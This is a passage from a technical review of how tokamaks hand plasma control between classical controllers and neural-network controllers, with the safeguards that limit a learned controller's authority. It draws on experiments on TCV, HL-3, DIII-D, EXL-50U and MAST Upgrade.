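Two controllers rarely output the same command. Suppose the classical controller is sending 400 volts to a coil when a network that outputs 700 takes over. The voltage jumps by 300 in one cycle, but the coil current changes gradually. An extra voltage $\Delta V$ increases the current's rate of change by $\Delta V/L$, where $L$ is the coil's inductance. With $L=10$ millihenries, the current gains an extra 30 amperes every millisecond, so a brief difference between the controllers may do little harm, but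 a lasting one can move the plasma. A jump in a requested *current* is harsher because the coil's own current controller then applies a large voltage to reach the new value.

A network that only supplies a measurement can still make the controller's command jump. In the first neural feedback on a tokamak, on COMPASS-D at Culham in the 1990s, a small network estimated the plasma's position and a few shape parameters, and the feedback system used these estimates to calculate its errors. If such a network replaces an estimator whose position estimate differs from its own by 5 mm, the error changes by 5 mm at once. With a gain of 50 volts per millimetre, the command jumps by 250 volts, although the plasma hasn't moved.

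The plasma may also be in a state that was rare or absent in the network's training. In one HL-3 test, the plasma was already displaced horizontally and accelerating when the network took over. The network pushed it in the right direction, but Wu and colleagues report that the position was not fully corrected. All the training episodes had started at 1,500 ms with the plasma of a single reference shot, whereas in live tests the network took over at 1,600 ms in other shots.

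A controller can still work despite a mismatch of this sort. *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose training started from the plasma at 500 ms in discharge 12030. The network took over discharge 12204 at 300 ms and controlled it for 650 ms. Its only inputs are the errors in plasma current, radial position and vertical position, which don't directly show how far the discharge has progressed.

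The training score was also designed to allow for a rough start. The plasma current changes slowly, so a large error can persist for a while after a handover. If all large errors scored practically zero, the score would hardly change whether the error grew or shrank. The score for current therefore falls gradually as the error increases. A 30% error in current scores almost 40 times as high as a 30% error in radial position, though both scores are small.

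The remaining hazard is outdated internal memory, such as a wound-up integral. The networks that took over on TCV (in 2022), DIII-D, HL-3 and EXL-50U avoid this because each command depends only on the current inputs. A recurrent network would need a recent history of the discharge before its first command. Running it in shadow mode just before the switch could supply that history, although it would contain the other controller's actions.

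### A hard switch on TCV

The 2022 experiments on TCV used the simplest mechanism. A traditional controller held the plasma's position and current until a preset time, 0.0872 seconds in the basic demonstration, and then the network took over all 19 control coils. This switch changed $\Lambda$ from 0 to $I$ between one 0.1 ms cycle and the next.

The network had to handle vertical stabilisation from its first command. This was easier because every simulated training episode had started at the handover, so the network had been trained on what followed, and because the plasma was only slightly elongated at that point. Later in the shot, the network increased the elongation (height divided by width) from 1.24 to 1.44, which raised the growth rate of the vertical instability to 150 per second. Even at that rate, a displacement grows by only 1.5% per control cycle, so there is plenty of time to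 correct one poor command.

The drawback is that someone must know the handover state in advance. For an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, the team had to give the simulator a different starting state and vary the initial currents in the coils that drive the plasma current.

### Blending the commands

Wang and colleagues used a gradual handover on TCV. In pulse 87970 the coils followed pre-programmed current references until 0.175 seconds. Over the next 0.025 seconds the control system moved in a straight line from those references to the ones computed by the network. They don't use the symbol $\Lambda$, but their procedure amounts to $\Lambda=\lambda I$ with

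$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-0.175}{0.025},\qquad 0.175\le t\le 0.200$$

At 0.185 seconds, $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the programmed current for a coil at that moment is 2,000 amperes and the network's output is 2,300, the reference is $0.6\times2{,}000+0.4\times2{,}300=2{,}120$ amperes. If the difference stays at 300 amperes, the handover adds it to the reference at 12 amperes per millisecond.

The handover blends references, while the faster classical loops that track them keep running throughout, so control of vertical stabilisation is never transferred. The outgoing reference is also a fixed programme, so the transition doesn't mix two competing shape controllers.

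On HL-3, the PCS blends the coil voltage commands by sending a weighted sum of the PID and network outputs, with the weight of the incoming controller rising linearly. The transition lasted 10 ms in the first series of experiments and 30 ms in the second. The controller runs at 1 kHz, so a 10 ms transition spans about ten commands. If the two controllers' commands differ by a constant 300 volts, the blend changes the voltage by 30 volts per command over 10 ms, or by 10 volts per command over 30 ms. By comparison, the team limits changes in the network's own commands to 20 volts per millisecond.

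Blending voltages mixes two feedback controllers, which carries the stability risk described earlier. Guo and colleagues also used a 10 ms transition, but handed over only the slower loops. They kept the fast vertical coils under PID control because the full network cycle was too slow for them.

It is difficult to judge how smooth these handovers were from the published error figures, because they leave out the switch. Guo and colleagues calculated their errors between 500 and 800 ms to exclude the effects of the takeover at 300 ms. For their later controllers, Subbotin and colleagues used the last 100 ms of each period of network control, for a similar reason. Both choices are sensible for measuring how well a controller holds a plasma.

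### Testing at the end of other teams' shots

On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues let their network override the standard shape controller at the end of other teams' shots. They do not describe any blending between the two controllers. The network had control for half a second in the first test and for three seconds in the next shot.

DIII-D has a patch panel that determines which coils are active and which way their currents flow, and each network is trained for one arrangement. The arrangement can change between shots, though it usually stays the same for a whole experimental day. A team that wants to test a network at the end of another experiment's shot therefore needs an experiment that uses the right arrangement and has a plasma close to the network's target shape.

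The HL-3 team planned around the same difficulty. They chose shot 6226 as their reference partly because many of the planned experiments used similar settings, which gave the network more chances to take over. Other teams' experiments ran until 1,500 ms. The HL-3 team then waited another 100 ms before handing control to the network, because switching off the heating could disturb the plasma and confuse the results.

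Testing the network late in a discharge sacrifices little, but the plasma has to survive until then. The two HL-3 series cover 13 shot numbers, and the network took control in only six of them. In the first series, which ran while engineers were still developing the fast vertical control system, the flat-top lasted past 1,600 ms in only three of eight shots. By the time of a late test, the solenoid may also have used up most of its range, which matters on HL-3 because the network commands that coil too.

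A controller that could take over at any time would be easier to schedule. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for HL-3 starting from random moments in 1,115 recorded discharges instead of one handover state. In a simulation based on recorded shot 6338, the network controlled the plasma from 1,000 to 2,000 ms. The simulator had supported real experiments for only about 400 ms at a time, so the second half of the run is weaker evidence than the first. The simulation also started from a recorded plasma state with no outgoing controller, so it tested whether the network could cope with that state, but not whether the PCS could pass control to it smoothly.

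### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers have a standard remedy for the jump, called bumpless transfer. They set the incoming controller's internal state so that its first command equals the last command of the outgoing controller. For a controller with proportional and integral terms, $u_n=K_P e+z$, the integral at the switching time $t_0$ should be

$$z(t_0)=u_c(t_0)-K_P\,e(t_0)$$

If the classical command is 400 volts, the error 2 mm and the gain 50 volts per millimetre, then $z$ must start at 300 volts. Starting it at zero would give a first command of 100 volts. The correction described earlier for integrators in shadow mode makes much the same adjustment continuously, so the controller is ready to take over at any time.

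A network without memory has no such state to set. One solution is to add the initial disagreement to its command and let it fade over a time $\tau$:

$$u(t)=u_n(t)+\big[u_c(t_0)-u_n(t_0)\big]\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}$$

With the 400 and 700 volts from before and $\tau=10$ ms, the coil receives 400 volts at the switch, about 590 after 10 ms and 685 after 30 ms, provided the network's request stays at 700. The network's reaction to any new movement of the plasma reaches the coil in full from the first cycle, whereas in a blend at $\lambda=0.4$ only 40% of it does and the classical controller supplies the rest. If the network is too weak to hold the plasma, this therefore becomes apparent sooner with a fading offset than with a blend.

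The published accounts of TCV's 2022 experiments, of pulse 87970 and of the DIII-D override don't report bumpless transfer. The linear blend in pulse 87970 does avoid an initial jump, because at $\lambda=0$ the reference is still entirely the old one. The blend on HL-3 also avoids an initial jump. However, a continuous command doesn't guarantee stability.

### Returning control to the classical system

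HL-3 has the clearest record of a return to classical control. In its first attempts, the network was in control for 100 ms, followed by a 10 ms transition back to PID. Wu and colleagues report that the PID and vertical control systems could not adequately suppress the voltage variations that followed, and that the plasma frequently disrupted.

In the second series, the same network ran for 100, 260 and 400 ms in three shots, and none of them disrupted. The longer, 30 ms transitions may have helped, but the fast vertical control system had also matured by then, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated from these experiments.

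In one of those shots, 12777, the team held all the coil voltages at their last values for 30 ms after the network's control ended at 1,700 ms. With no controller active, the plasma current and shape began to oscillate. A PCS that only freezes its outputs when a network fails would therefore have little time to bring in another controller.

The classical controller may also have to take over a plasma in a state that it would never have produced. On EXL-50U, the network drove some coil currents above their planned values and others almost to zero. The PID controller there adds corrections to voltages pre-computed for the original plan, so an abrupt return to it could pull the coils towards currents that no longer suit the plasma. If the PID controller kept running while the network was in control, its integral terms may also have wound up.

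Most of the other campaigns avoided the problem by letting the network run until the shot ended or was shutting down:

| Campaign | Start of learned control | Switch | End of learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, 2022 basic demonstration | 87.2 ms | hard | the network lowers the current for shutdown |
| TCV, pulse 87970 | 175 ms | references blended over 25 ms | disruption during an early ramp-down |
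| DIII-D, shot 201382 | during the discharge | override, no blend reported | end of discharge |
| HL-3, first series | 1,600 ms | voltages blended over 10 ms | return to PID, frequent disruptions |
| HL-3, second series | 1,600 ms | voltages blended over 30 ms | return to PID, with voltages frozen first in shot 12777; no disruptions |
| EXL-50U, discharge 12204 | 300 ms | 10 ms transition | 950 ms, return not described |

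In the 2022 demonstration on TCV, the network returned the plasma to its condition at the handover, then lowered the current to 70 kA for a safe shutdown. In pulse 87970, the control system began an early ramp-down as intended, but the protection system wrongly classified the rapid fall in current as a disruption and disabled hardware, which caused an actual disruption.

Most of these endings were planned. A return in an emergency would be harder, because it could come at any moment and with the plasma already in trouble. Guo and colleagues note that their network has no hard safety guarantees and needs both a fallback PID controller and an interlock. In the first HL-3 series, even a return at a preset time with a prepared transition often ended in a disruption, which suggests that relying on the PID controller alone is risky.

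## Limited authority: restricting what a learned controller may command

A return to classical control can fail, so laboratories also limit what a learned controller can do while it has control. They restrict which actuators it commands, how large its commands may be and how fast they may change, or how long it stays in control. They can also pass its output through a classical loop instead of sending it straight to the power supplies. These measures guard against different faults, and some make the plasma harder to control.

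### Fewer actuators

On EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues gave their network the slower loops and kept the fast vertical coils under PID control. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, giving their network only the vertical-stabilisation coil and leaving the other loops to the existing system.

The learned controller commands only one coil, but that coil matters more than most because it controls the plasma's vertical position. Of 251 recent EXL-50U discharges, 95 disrupted, and loss of vertical position caused 77% of those disruptions. Limiting the controller to one coil still makes faults easier to trace. If the plasma drifts sideways, the engineers can look first at the classical loops.

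The network held the plasma in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 ms of PID control with the first 100 ms of network control. The average position error was typically 1 to 5 mm under both, and the network used less voltage in every shot. But PID always came first, so the plasma settling during the discharge could explain some of the difference.

### Clamps on size and rate

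A network can output a far too large command if a sensor fails or the plasma leaves the range of the training data. A clamp keeps the command within a fixed limit, whatever the cause. In their simulations, Xing and colleagues limited the coil voltage to 190 volts in either direction. In one test the network's root-mean-square voltage was 24 volts, well below the limit. But a clamp can't catch a wrong command that falls within the limit. If the correct command is +100 volts and the network outputs −100, the coil still receives −100.

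Tightening the clamp reduces the damage from a wrong command, but it also weakens the right ones. Take the earlier model of vertical position, $\dot x=\gamma x+bu$, and limit the command to $|u|\le U$. Even a perfect controller can then recover the plasma only if

$$|x|<\frac{bU}{\gamma}$$

If the full voltage pushes the plasma back at 2 metres per second and the growth rate is 100 per second, the controller can recover from any displacement below 20 mm. With half the voltage, it can recover only from displacements below 10 mm. A rate limit has a similar effect. If the voltage takes 10 ms to rise from zero to its full value, the plasma keeps moving in the meantime, and the largest recoverable displacement falls from 20 to about 13 mm. Tight clamps are therefore better suited to heating and gas than to the coils that keep the plasma off the wall.

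A voltage clamp limits how fast a coil current changes, but not how large the current can become. In the 10-millihenry coil of the earlier example, a steady 100 volts adds 5,000 amperes in half a second if the coil's resistance is negligible. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of EAST, a tokamak in Hefei, China, that limits both the rate of change and the current. The supply voltage and the coil's inductance determine the largest change in current per 1 ms step, and the current may not exceed the coil's rating of 12.5 kA.

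### Short time windows

Xing and colleagues also set a time window for each trial. In shot 20177, the network had control from 550 to 750 ms, and the existing system had control before and after. Such a window protects the rest of the discharge but offers little protection while it is open, because a network controlling the vertical coil can lose the plasma within milliseconds.

Shot 20177 also shows the weakness of ending the window at a fixed time. For the first 100 ms of the window, the plasma stayed close to its target height. At 650 ms the plasma current began to ramp down, and for the rest of the window the plasma drifted and its oscillations grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. Ending the window when the current left its flat-top would have stopped the trial before the network had to control a plasma that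 its training suited poorly.

### Requests to a classical loop

A learned controller can set targets for coil currents, beam power or plasma shape and leave a classical controller to reach them. On TCV, for example, Wang and colleagues' network sets targets for the coil currents. The classical loop reads fresh measurements every cycle, so vertical stabilisation continues even if the network's targets arrive late. Engineers can also limit the target currents directly, which avoids the problem with voltage clamps.

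However, the classical loop cannot check whether a requested current is sensible. If the network requests a current that pushes the plasma towards the wall, a good current controller will deliver it accurately. The position loops may oppose this motion, but then two controllers are sending conflicting commands to the same coils.

### PACMAN: four blocks and three levels

DIII-D combines several of these restrictions in a program called PACMAN ("Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning"). Most teams had previously built their learned controllers as stand-alone demonstrations, and PACMAN gives them a common framework. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes its purpose similarly. In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein and colleagues count nine experiments that have used PACMAN, including several on heating and on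 avoiding instabilities.

The design assumes that control algorithms belong to three levels:

| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute hardware commands and read raw signals | find the supply voltage for a desired coil current |
| 2 | process measurements and translate general requests | switch beams on and off to deliver an average power |
| 3 | pursue the aim of the experiment | choose the beam power that will hold a target pressure |

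PACMAN is at Level 3 and sends its requests to Level 2. Rothstein and colleagues compare the arrangement to a control room, where experimentalists ask physics operators for a certain plasma, and the operators work with the engineers who run the equipment. An operator can tell an experimentalist that a plan is out of reach. DIII-D does not enforce the three levels, and some of its algorithms span two of them, so the safeguards on a network's requests depend on which algorithm handles them.

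Data in PACMAN pass through four blocks in order. The first gathers and checks the measurements. For example, the real-time equilibrium reconstruction supplies a signal that shows whether its calculation converged. The block passes any errors to the later blocks and reports them to the control room, so that staff can repair a faulty diagnostic before the next shot.

The second block runs the models, which may be neural networks or ordinary physics formulas. Each model scales its inputs in its own way. For two networks that predict instabilities, the team also guarded against calculations overflowing and producing meaningless numbers.

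The third block holds the controllers, which turn model outputs into actuator requests. A controller can be as simple as a threshold on a predicted risk. Models can't exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers. If two models or two controllers need to interact, the designers combine them into one. Because of this rule, no model has to wait for another, and the team will be able to run the models in parallel later. The rule also means that nothing in the third block prevents two controllers from making incompatible requests, so the fourth block has to deal with them.

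### When PACMAN issues no command

If an essential input or model has an error, the controller that depends on it issues no command in that cycle. Rothstein and colleagues chose this rule for safety, but warn that "inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action".

Engineers have to decide in advance what an actuator will do when the controller sends no command. Suppose a controller is lowering the beam power because an instability is growing, and it stops issuing requests when the temperature measurement fails. The instability may continue to grow if the beams stay at their last power, but the plasma will suddenly lose heat and rotation if they switch off. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that future versions could have default actions, such as a prepared ramp-down.

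The rule is tolerable because PACMAN controls quantities that change slowly. PACMAN's designers consider it unsuitable for stopping vertical displacements, which can end a discharge in less than a millisecond.

The fourth block first checks whether controllers have sent conflicting commands to the same actuator. If they have, PACMAN sends neither command and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive. One controller might request 8 megawatts of beam power to raise the pressure while another requests 4 megawatts to prevent an instability. Under the present rule, PACMAN would discard both requests, including the protective one, when the plasma needs it. The team proposes adding requests together in future. One controller would set a base power $P_0$ and the other a small correction $\Delta P$, so that the beams deliver $P_0+\Delta P$. This works for corrections,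 but an emergency would still need a rule that gives one controller priority.

The block then applies the final clamps, which set a minimum and a maximum for gas-valve voltages, beam power and microwave power. They also limit the mirror angles and the currents in the coils that make small three-dimensional adjustments to the field. For one of the beam controllers, they limit how quickly the power may change. Many of these limits exist at lower levels too, but repeating them here protects the machine if a lower-level limit is missing or wrongly set. Because the clamps come last, they apply to every learned controller in PACMAN.

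### Four steps on MAST Upgrade

MAST Upgrade is the clearest example of widening a learned controller's authority from shot to shot. After the shadow runs, operators replaced the scheduled sensitivity matrix with the learned one for a few shape parameters, then for more. The classical shape controller, its gains and the machine-protection limits stayed in place throughout.

| Shot | Parameters using the learned matrix | Parameters using the scheduled matrix | Outcome |
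|---|---|---|---|
| 53996 | outer radius, inner radius, X-point height | nose gap | ran for its programmed duration |
| 54000 | the same three and the strike point | nose gap | protection trip at 563 ms |
| 54002 | the same four, X-point radius and squareness gap | none | control lost near 380 ms |
| 54168 | all seven | none | reached its programmed ramp-down at 1 s, with rougher tracking |

Amorisco and colleagues based shot 53996 on an earlier discharge with a current of 750 kA, two heating beams and a constant shape. The learned matrix took over three parameters at 185 ms, and all three stayed close to their targets. The coils carried currents calculated with the learned matrix for the first time, which gave the first evidence of how the real plasma would respond to them. The shot also showed that the two kinds of matrix could work side by side.

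As a further precaution in this shot, the team included the squareness gap in the matrix inversion, although no feedback loop controlled it. The inversion then gives coil currents meant to change the outer radius, for example, without changing the squareness gap. This lets operators protect a quantity from side effects without having the controller correct it. The protection depends on the accuracy of the matrix, because nothing corrects the gap if it drifts anyway.

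Holding a constant shape is an easy test because the scheduled matrix also suits it, so shot 54000 included deliberate changes. The targets for the outer radius and the X-point height moved away from their starting values and back, and the plasma followed them. Meanwhile, the strike point was meant to sweep outwards from about 0.8 to 1.4 metres between 400 and 600 ms. It followed the planned path until 563 ms, when a protection system connected to probes in the machine ended the shot.

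Amorisco and colleagues don't attribute the trip to the learned controller. Other attempts at this exhaust configuration in the same session had hit the same limit, and the team suspects that the real-time estimate of the strike point was biased near the outer tiles. If so, the controller was accurately following a wrong measurement. Limits on its commands would not have revealed the error, but a separate interlock with its own sensors could have.

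Shot 54002 was the first in which the learned matrix handled all the active shape control. The matrix started earlier, at 150 ms, and had to stretch the plasma vertically while moving the exhaust outwards. This combination has been hard to hold reliably on MAST Upgrade. The team designed the method for cases like this, in which the plasma's response changes so much during the shot that a schedule is hard to prepare. To avoid another trip, the team limited the sweep to 1.2 metres. A separate reconstruction after the shot confirmed that the plasma completed the requested change of shape. Near 380 ms, however, the plasma touched the divertor nose, a part of the wall at the entrance to the exhaust chamber, and the shape controller lost control.

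The pre-shot simulation did not predict this contact. Amorisco and colleagues point out that no loop was controlling the nose gap, which the scheduled matrix had handled in the reference discharge. The plasma could therefore move towards the nose while all six controlled parameters stayed near their targets. This step gave the learned matrix more parameters to control and also removed a constraint on the plasma that the earlier shots had kept, so counting the parameters under learned control would not have shown the added risk.

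Shot 54168 put all seven parameters under feedback, including the nose gap. MAST Upgrade shots do not normally do this, because several parameters respond similarly to the coils. The plasma departed from its requested shape at about 0.50 and 0.77 seconds but recovered both times, and the shot reached its programmed end. It showed that the method could maintain control for 850 ms in a demanding task, and it revealed a weakness in the inversion that had not appeared in the easier shots.

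### Why seven parameters were harder than three

Near 0.50 seconds, the nose gap and the strike point responded to the coils in almost the same way. To move one without the other, the controller had to use large currents that nearly cancelled. In shot 53996, a 1 cm shape correction required at most about 1,000 to 2,000 amperes, combined over all the coils. The figure was considerably higher for much of shot 54168, so small measurement errors also produced larger current requests. Amorisco and colleagues think this probably contributed to the rough tracking, but note that the comparison doesn't prove it.

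They plan to damp the inversion. Let $\sigma$ be the strength with which the coils can change the shape in a particular direction. The ordinary pseudoinverse multiplies a requested change by $1/\sigma$, while a damped version multiplies it by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2+\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of damping. With $\alpha=0.1$, a strong direction with $\sigma=1$ hardly changes, from 1 to 0.99. In a weak direction with $\sigma=0.02$, the factor falls from 50 to 1.9. The price is that the plasma then makes only about 4% of the requested change in the weak direction. In effect, the damping takes away authority only where the controller would need extreme currents to use it.

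Clamping each coil separately is cruder than scaling all the requests together, because it changes the ratio between them. Suppose a correction requires 200 amperes in one coil and 1,000 in another, and the limit is 500. Clamping gives 200 and 500, a different combination that will disturb other parts of the shape. Scaling both requests by half gives 100 and 500, which moves the plasma in the intended direction but only half as far.

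The team lacked the machine time to compare the learned matrix systematically with the scheduled one, so the four shots did not test whether the learned matrix is better. The steps also changed several things, including the target shape, the starting time and the set of controlled parameters, so the differences between shots can't be attributed to wider authority alone. Marshall and colleagues list further safety constraints and better handling of unexpected deviations as future work.

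### Should a classical layer stay for good?

The laboratory could lift these restrictions as it gains confidence in the controller. Some teams would rather keep a classical layer between the network and the hardware permanently, while others want the network to replace the classical loops altogether.

The main reason to keep the layer is to protect the machine. Wang and colleagues argue that it separates the network from the hardware and gives engineers a place to add safeguards. The layer also simplifies the network's task. Their network only has to find the coil currents for a desired shape at one moment, so it can learn from static calculations, and training took about six hours on one graphics processor. They add that a fast enough physics code could one day replace the network, which may appeal to operators of power-producing tokamaks, where safety matters most. On MAST Upgrade, Amorisco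 and colleagues emphasize that the layer keeps control familiar to operators, who can still see which shape error led to which coil request and don't have to retrain the network for each new type of discharge.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) argues for replacing the conventional control loops with a learned controller, based on TCV experiments in which one network commanded all 19 control coils. In a conventional design, engineers have to keep the separate loops from interfering with each other and rework much of the design for each new configuration. With reinforcement learning, they describe the desired plasma and training finds the commands. Even the two-plasma experiment needed little more than a new starting state and a new scoring rule.

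A single network can also use the coils in ways that a layered design rules out. Conventional systems usually assign some coils to driving the plasma current and others to shaping the plasma. Degrave and colleagues' network used a varying mixture of both to sustain the current. It also learned to avoid a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can get stuck at zero when a coil current changes direction. The team penalised currents near zero during training, and the network responded by applying more voltage when a current crossed zero, which a simple clamp could not have made it do.

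The two sides disagree most about safety limits. Degrave and colleagues trained their network to respect the limits by ending a simulated episode, with a large penalty, whenever it broke one. The network learned to stay within them in simulation, but this method does not guarantee that it will do so in situations outside its training. A clamp on the network's commands holds in every situation, but engineers can add one without keeping a whole classical controller, so the need for hard limits does not by itself justify the classical layer. The stronger argument for that layer is that its feedback still works when the network is wrong.

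Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the radial-position loop may also push the coils against the network's commands, and that engineers have to limit how fast those commands vary. The classical parts can also be hard to understand. In early experiments, the plasma became radially unstable in a way that seemed related to the physics model of the vessel that the team used to calculate voltages. They never found the root cause, and solved the problem by leaving the vessel out of the calculation. On MAST Upgrade, the classical controller and all its limits were in place when control was lost in shot 54002.

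Subbotin and colleagues propose another form of protection for power plants, which will run only a narrow range of plasmas. The conditions in the training data would define normal operation, and anything outside them would count as a failure and trigger the machine's protection systems. This sets a clear limit without a classical controller, but the PCS would have to detect in real time when the plasma exceeded it, and each false alarm could end a discharge early. The limit may also be too strict. One of their networks, trained on a plasma with only brief 2-megawatt bursts of beam heating, kept control under a continuous 7.5 megawatts, although less accurately.

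Another advantage of the layered design was its generality. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues noted that their single network had handled a wide variety of shapes in simulation, which no reinforcement-learning controller had yet been shown to do. A month later, Adishchev and colleagues reported a reinforcement-learning controller that takes its targets as inputs, so engineers don't have to tune a new one for each planned discharge. They tested it on 1,024 simulated EAST ramp-ups with different currents, densities and shapes, all with two X-points. It formed the required shape in 86% of them and held it to the end in 58%. Most failures came at high current. The controller held the shape to the end in about 74% of cases with targets below 300 kA and 28% of those above.

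This weakens the claim that only a layered design can cover many shapes with one network, though the range was narrower than in Wang and colleagues' simulation and a 58% success rate is far too low for a real machine. Adishchev and colleagues also still left vertical stability to a conventional controller. The closest to a direct test of removing such a loop is DIII-D shot 201382, in which operators switched off the fast vertical loop partway through and control quality did not change.

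## TCV: full coil authority from the first tests, then a layered design

Researchers have run both kinds of design on TCV. A team from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs TCV, trained networks to command all the control coils directly. Wang and colleagues later put classical control loops between a different network and the same coils.

### Three early shots

Brendan Tracey of Google DeepMind presented the work of Degrave and colleagues at an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop in December 2023. His slides give durations for three early shots, 0.024 seconds for shot 66308 and 0.55 seconds for both 66725 and 70361.

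The durations are labelled only "real time". They probably give the length of plasma time shown in a slowed-down video, which may differ from the time the network was in control. For the two longer shots, 0.55 seconds would fit a run from 0.45 seconds, when the network took over in some of the team's other tests, to the one-second mark. At 10 kHz, the network could send 240 commands in 0.024 seconds and 5,500 in 0.55 seconds. Most likely, the plasma in shot 66308 was lost almost at once, and 417 shot numbers later the team could keep one for at least half a second.

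Tracey reported that the team had to redesign the training score repeatedly before the plasma was stable, and had to upgrade the simulator before a network succeeded, but he did not list the changes from shot to shot. The team first aimed to sustain the plasma, then to hold it in place, and then to control its shape. Shot 70361 illustrates the second goal, with a score based on the plasma's radial position, vertical position and current. It lasted as long as shot 66725, so any progress between the two was in how well the plasma behaved.

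Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar account from the Lausanne side. The team needed trial and error to find a score that worked for most cases. It also had to randomly vary the simulated plasma, sensor readings and coil voltages during training, because a network trained without this variation was not robust enough for the real machine.

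The term "zero-shot transfer" is accurate for each network, since nobody adjusted its weights after training, but the team did learn from the machine. They fitted their models of the sensors and power supplies to TCV data, and they changed the score after seeing how earlier networks used the coils. Tracey's summary, "Deployment mostly just worked!", fits the last step better than the whole campaign.

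His slides describe only one arrangement, in which the network sets all 19 coil voltages, so the early failures apparently happened at full authority too. That is acceptable on a machine that can survive losing its plasma. For tokamaks that can't, Degrave and colleagues recommend an interlock or a simpler fallback controller.

### A budget of 50 microseconds

In every cycle, the network receives 92 measurements: 34 from magnetic flux loops, 38 from local field probes, 19 coil currents, and the difference in current between the two ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current. It also receives the targets for that moment. A cycle lasts 100 µs. Signal processing and logging take half of it, leaving 50 µs for the network.

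The team met this limit by training two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the eventual total score after a given command. The actor uses these estimates to improve its commands, and only the actor runs on TCV. It has about 266,000 parameters and no memory. The critic has about 718,000 parameters and includes memory because a single set of measurements doesn't reveal the plasma's full state. Felici reports that training succeeded only with this kind of critic. Critics without memory performed worse, even with 3.4 million parameters.

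During training, the actor outputs an average and a spread for each voltage, and the program draws a random value from that range to explore different voltages. On TCV, only the average goes to the power supply, so the same inputs always produce the same command. The team removed the unused calculations, compiled the rest into a program that fits in the processor's fast cache memory, and built the shot's targets into the same file. An automated benchmark tested the timing of every compiled network before deployment.

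This benchmark is the only test between simulation and live control that the published account describes, and it measured only speed. A benchmark is most useful when it runs on the control computer itself, as the slower timings on MAST Upgrade's installed software showed, but the TCV team does not specify which computer it used.

The existing control software still routed the signals and applied the calibrations for both the network and the traditional controller. A badly calibrated sensor would therefore have affected ordinary shots too, where operators had a good chance of noticing the problem.

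### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

In the basic demonstration, the network raised the plasma current from 110 to 150 kA, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm, formed an X-point, and then reversed these changes. Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kA in current and 2 cm in shape reasonable, and the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm. They computed the shape error afterwards with an equilibrium reconstruction, which typically matches the boundary seen by cameras to about 1 cm, so the measured shape error was smaller than the uncertainty in the reconstruction.

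The other single-plasma experiments were harder, and most had larger errors:

| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demonstration | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Beam-heated, ITER-like shape | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake (two X-points close together) | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The plasma with an elongation of 1.9 was the hardest test of stability. Its vertical displacement grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, or about 15% between commands. The shot ran without a classical vertical loop, so it is strong evidence that the network could stabilise the plasma by itself.

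The team approached the heated plasma more cautiously. It first ran the network without heating, in shot 70599, then ran it again with the same targets in shot 70600, where the beams switched on at 0.65 seconds. The two shots behaved similarly up to that point. The network controlled all its coils in both shots, so the team increased only the difficulty of the plasma. The unheated run also provided a repeat measurement, which is rare in these campaigns, so the team could attribute the later divergence between the shots to the heating with some confidence.

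The network did not control every coil in every test. For the experiment with two separate plasmas, the team disconnected the fast vertical-control coil inside the vessel because it judged that coil's field unnecessary. The network held both plasmas for the full 200 ms of the test.

### Coil behaviour that the simulator left out

The simulator represented each power supply by a delay, a fixed bias and a random offset. It left out the real supplies' tendency to stick at zero when the controller requested too low a voltage. The sticking depended on how the power system processed requests, and the team found it hard to model.

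The team's remedy, a penalty for coil currents near zero, encourages higher voltages because they move the current through the penalized range faster. As a rough example, suppose the penalty applies within 100 amperes of zero and the coil's inductance is 10 millihenries. At 20 volts the current takes 100 ms to cross the range, so the network incurs the penalty for 1,000 cycles. At 200 volts it takes 10 ms, or 100 cycles. The method doesn't require an accurate model of the fault, but someone has to know the fault exists.

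Full authority also let the network use the coils in a way that was bad for the machine. TCV's two ohmic coils should carry nearly equal currents, but the score did not initially require this, and the network tended to use a group of shaping coils in place of one ohmic coil. The plasma current was fine, but the resulting magnetic forces loaded the machine's structure. For later shots, the team added a term to the score to keep the two currents close. A conventional design that ties the ohmic coils together would have prevented the problem.

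### Errors that do not fade

The 2022 networks often settled slightly off target, for example in elongation. They also had a significant bias in plasma current, according to *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023; published in *Fusion Engineering and Design*, January 2024).

A network without memory has no integral term to remove such errors. Recurrent networks could build one, but Tracey and colleagues considered them more likely to depend on quirks of the simulator. They instead calculated the average error in plasma current so far and gave it to the network as an extra input:

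$$\bar e_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}e_i$$

An average keeps the input within a convenient range, but it is weaker than an integral. If the error stays at 1 kA, its integral keeps growing while its average stays at 1 kA. In a simple linear model, let a disturbance shift the current by $d$, so that the remaining error is $e=d-u$, and let the controller respond with $u=Ke+K_a\bar e$. Once everything is steady, $\bar e=e$ and

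$$e=\frac{d}{1+K+K_a}$$

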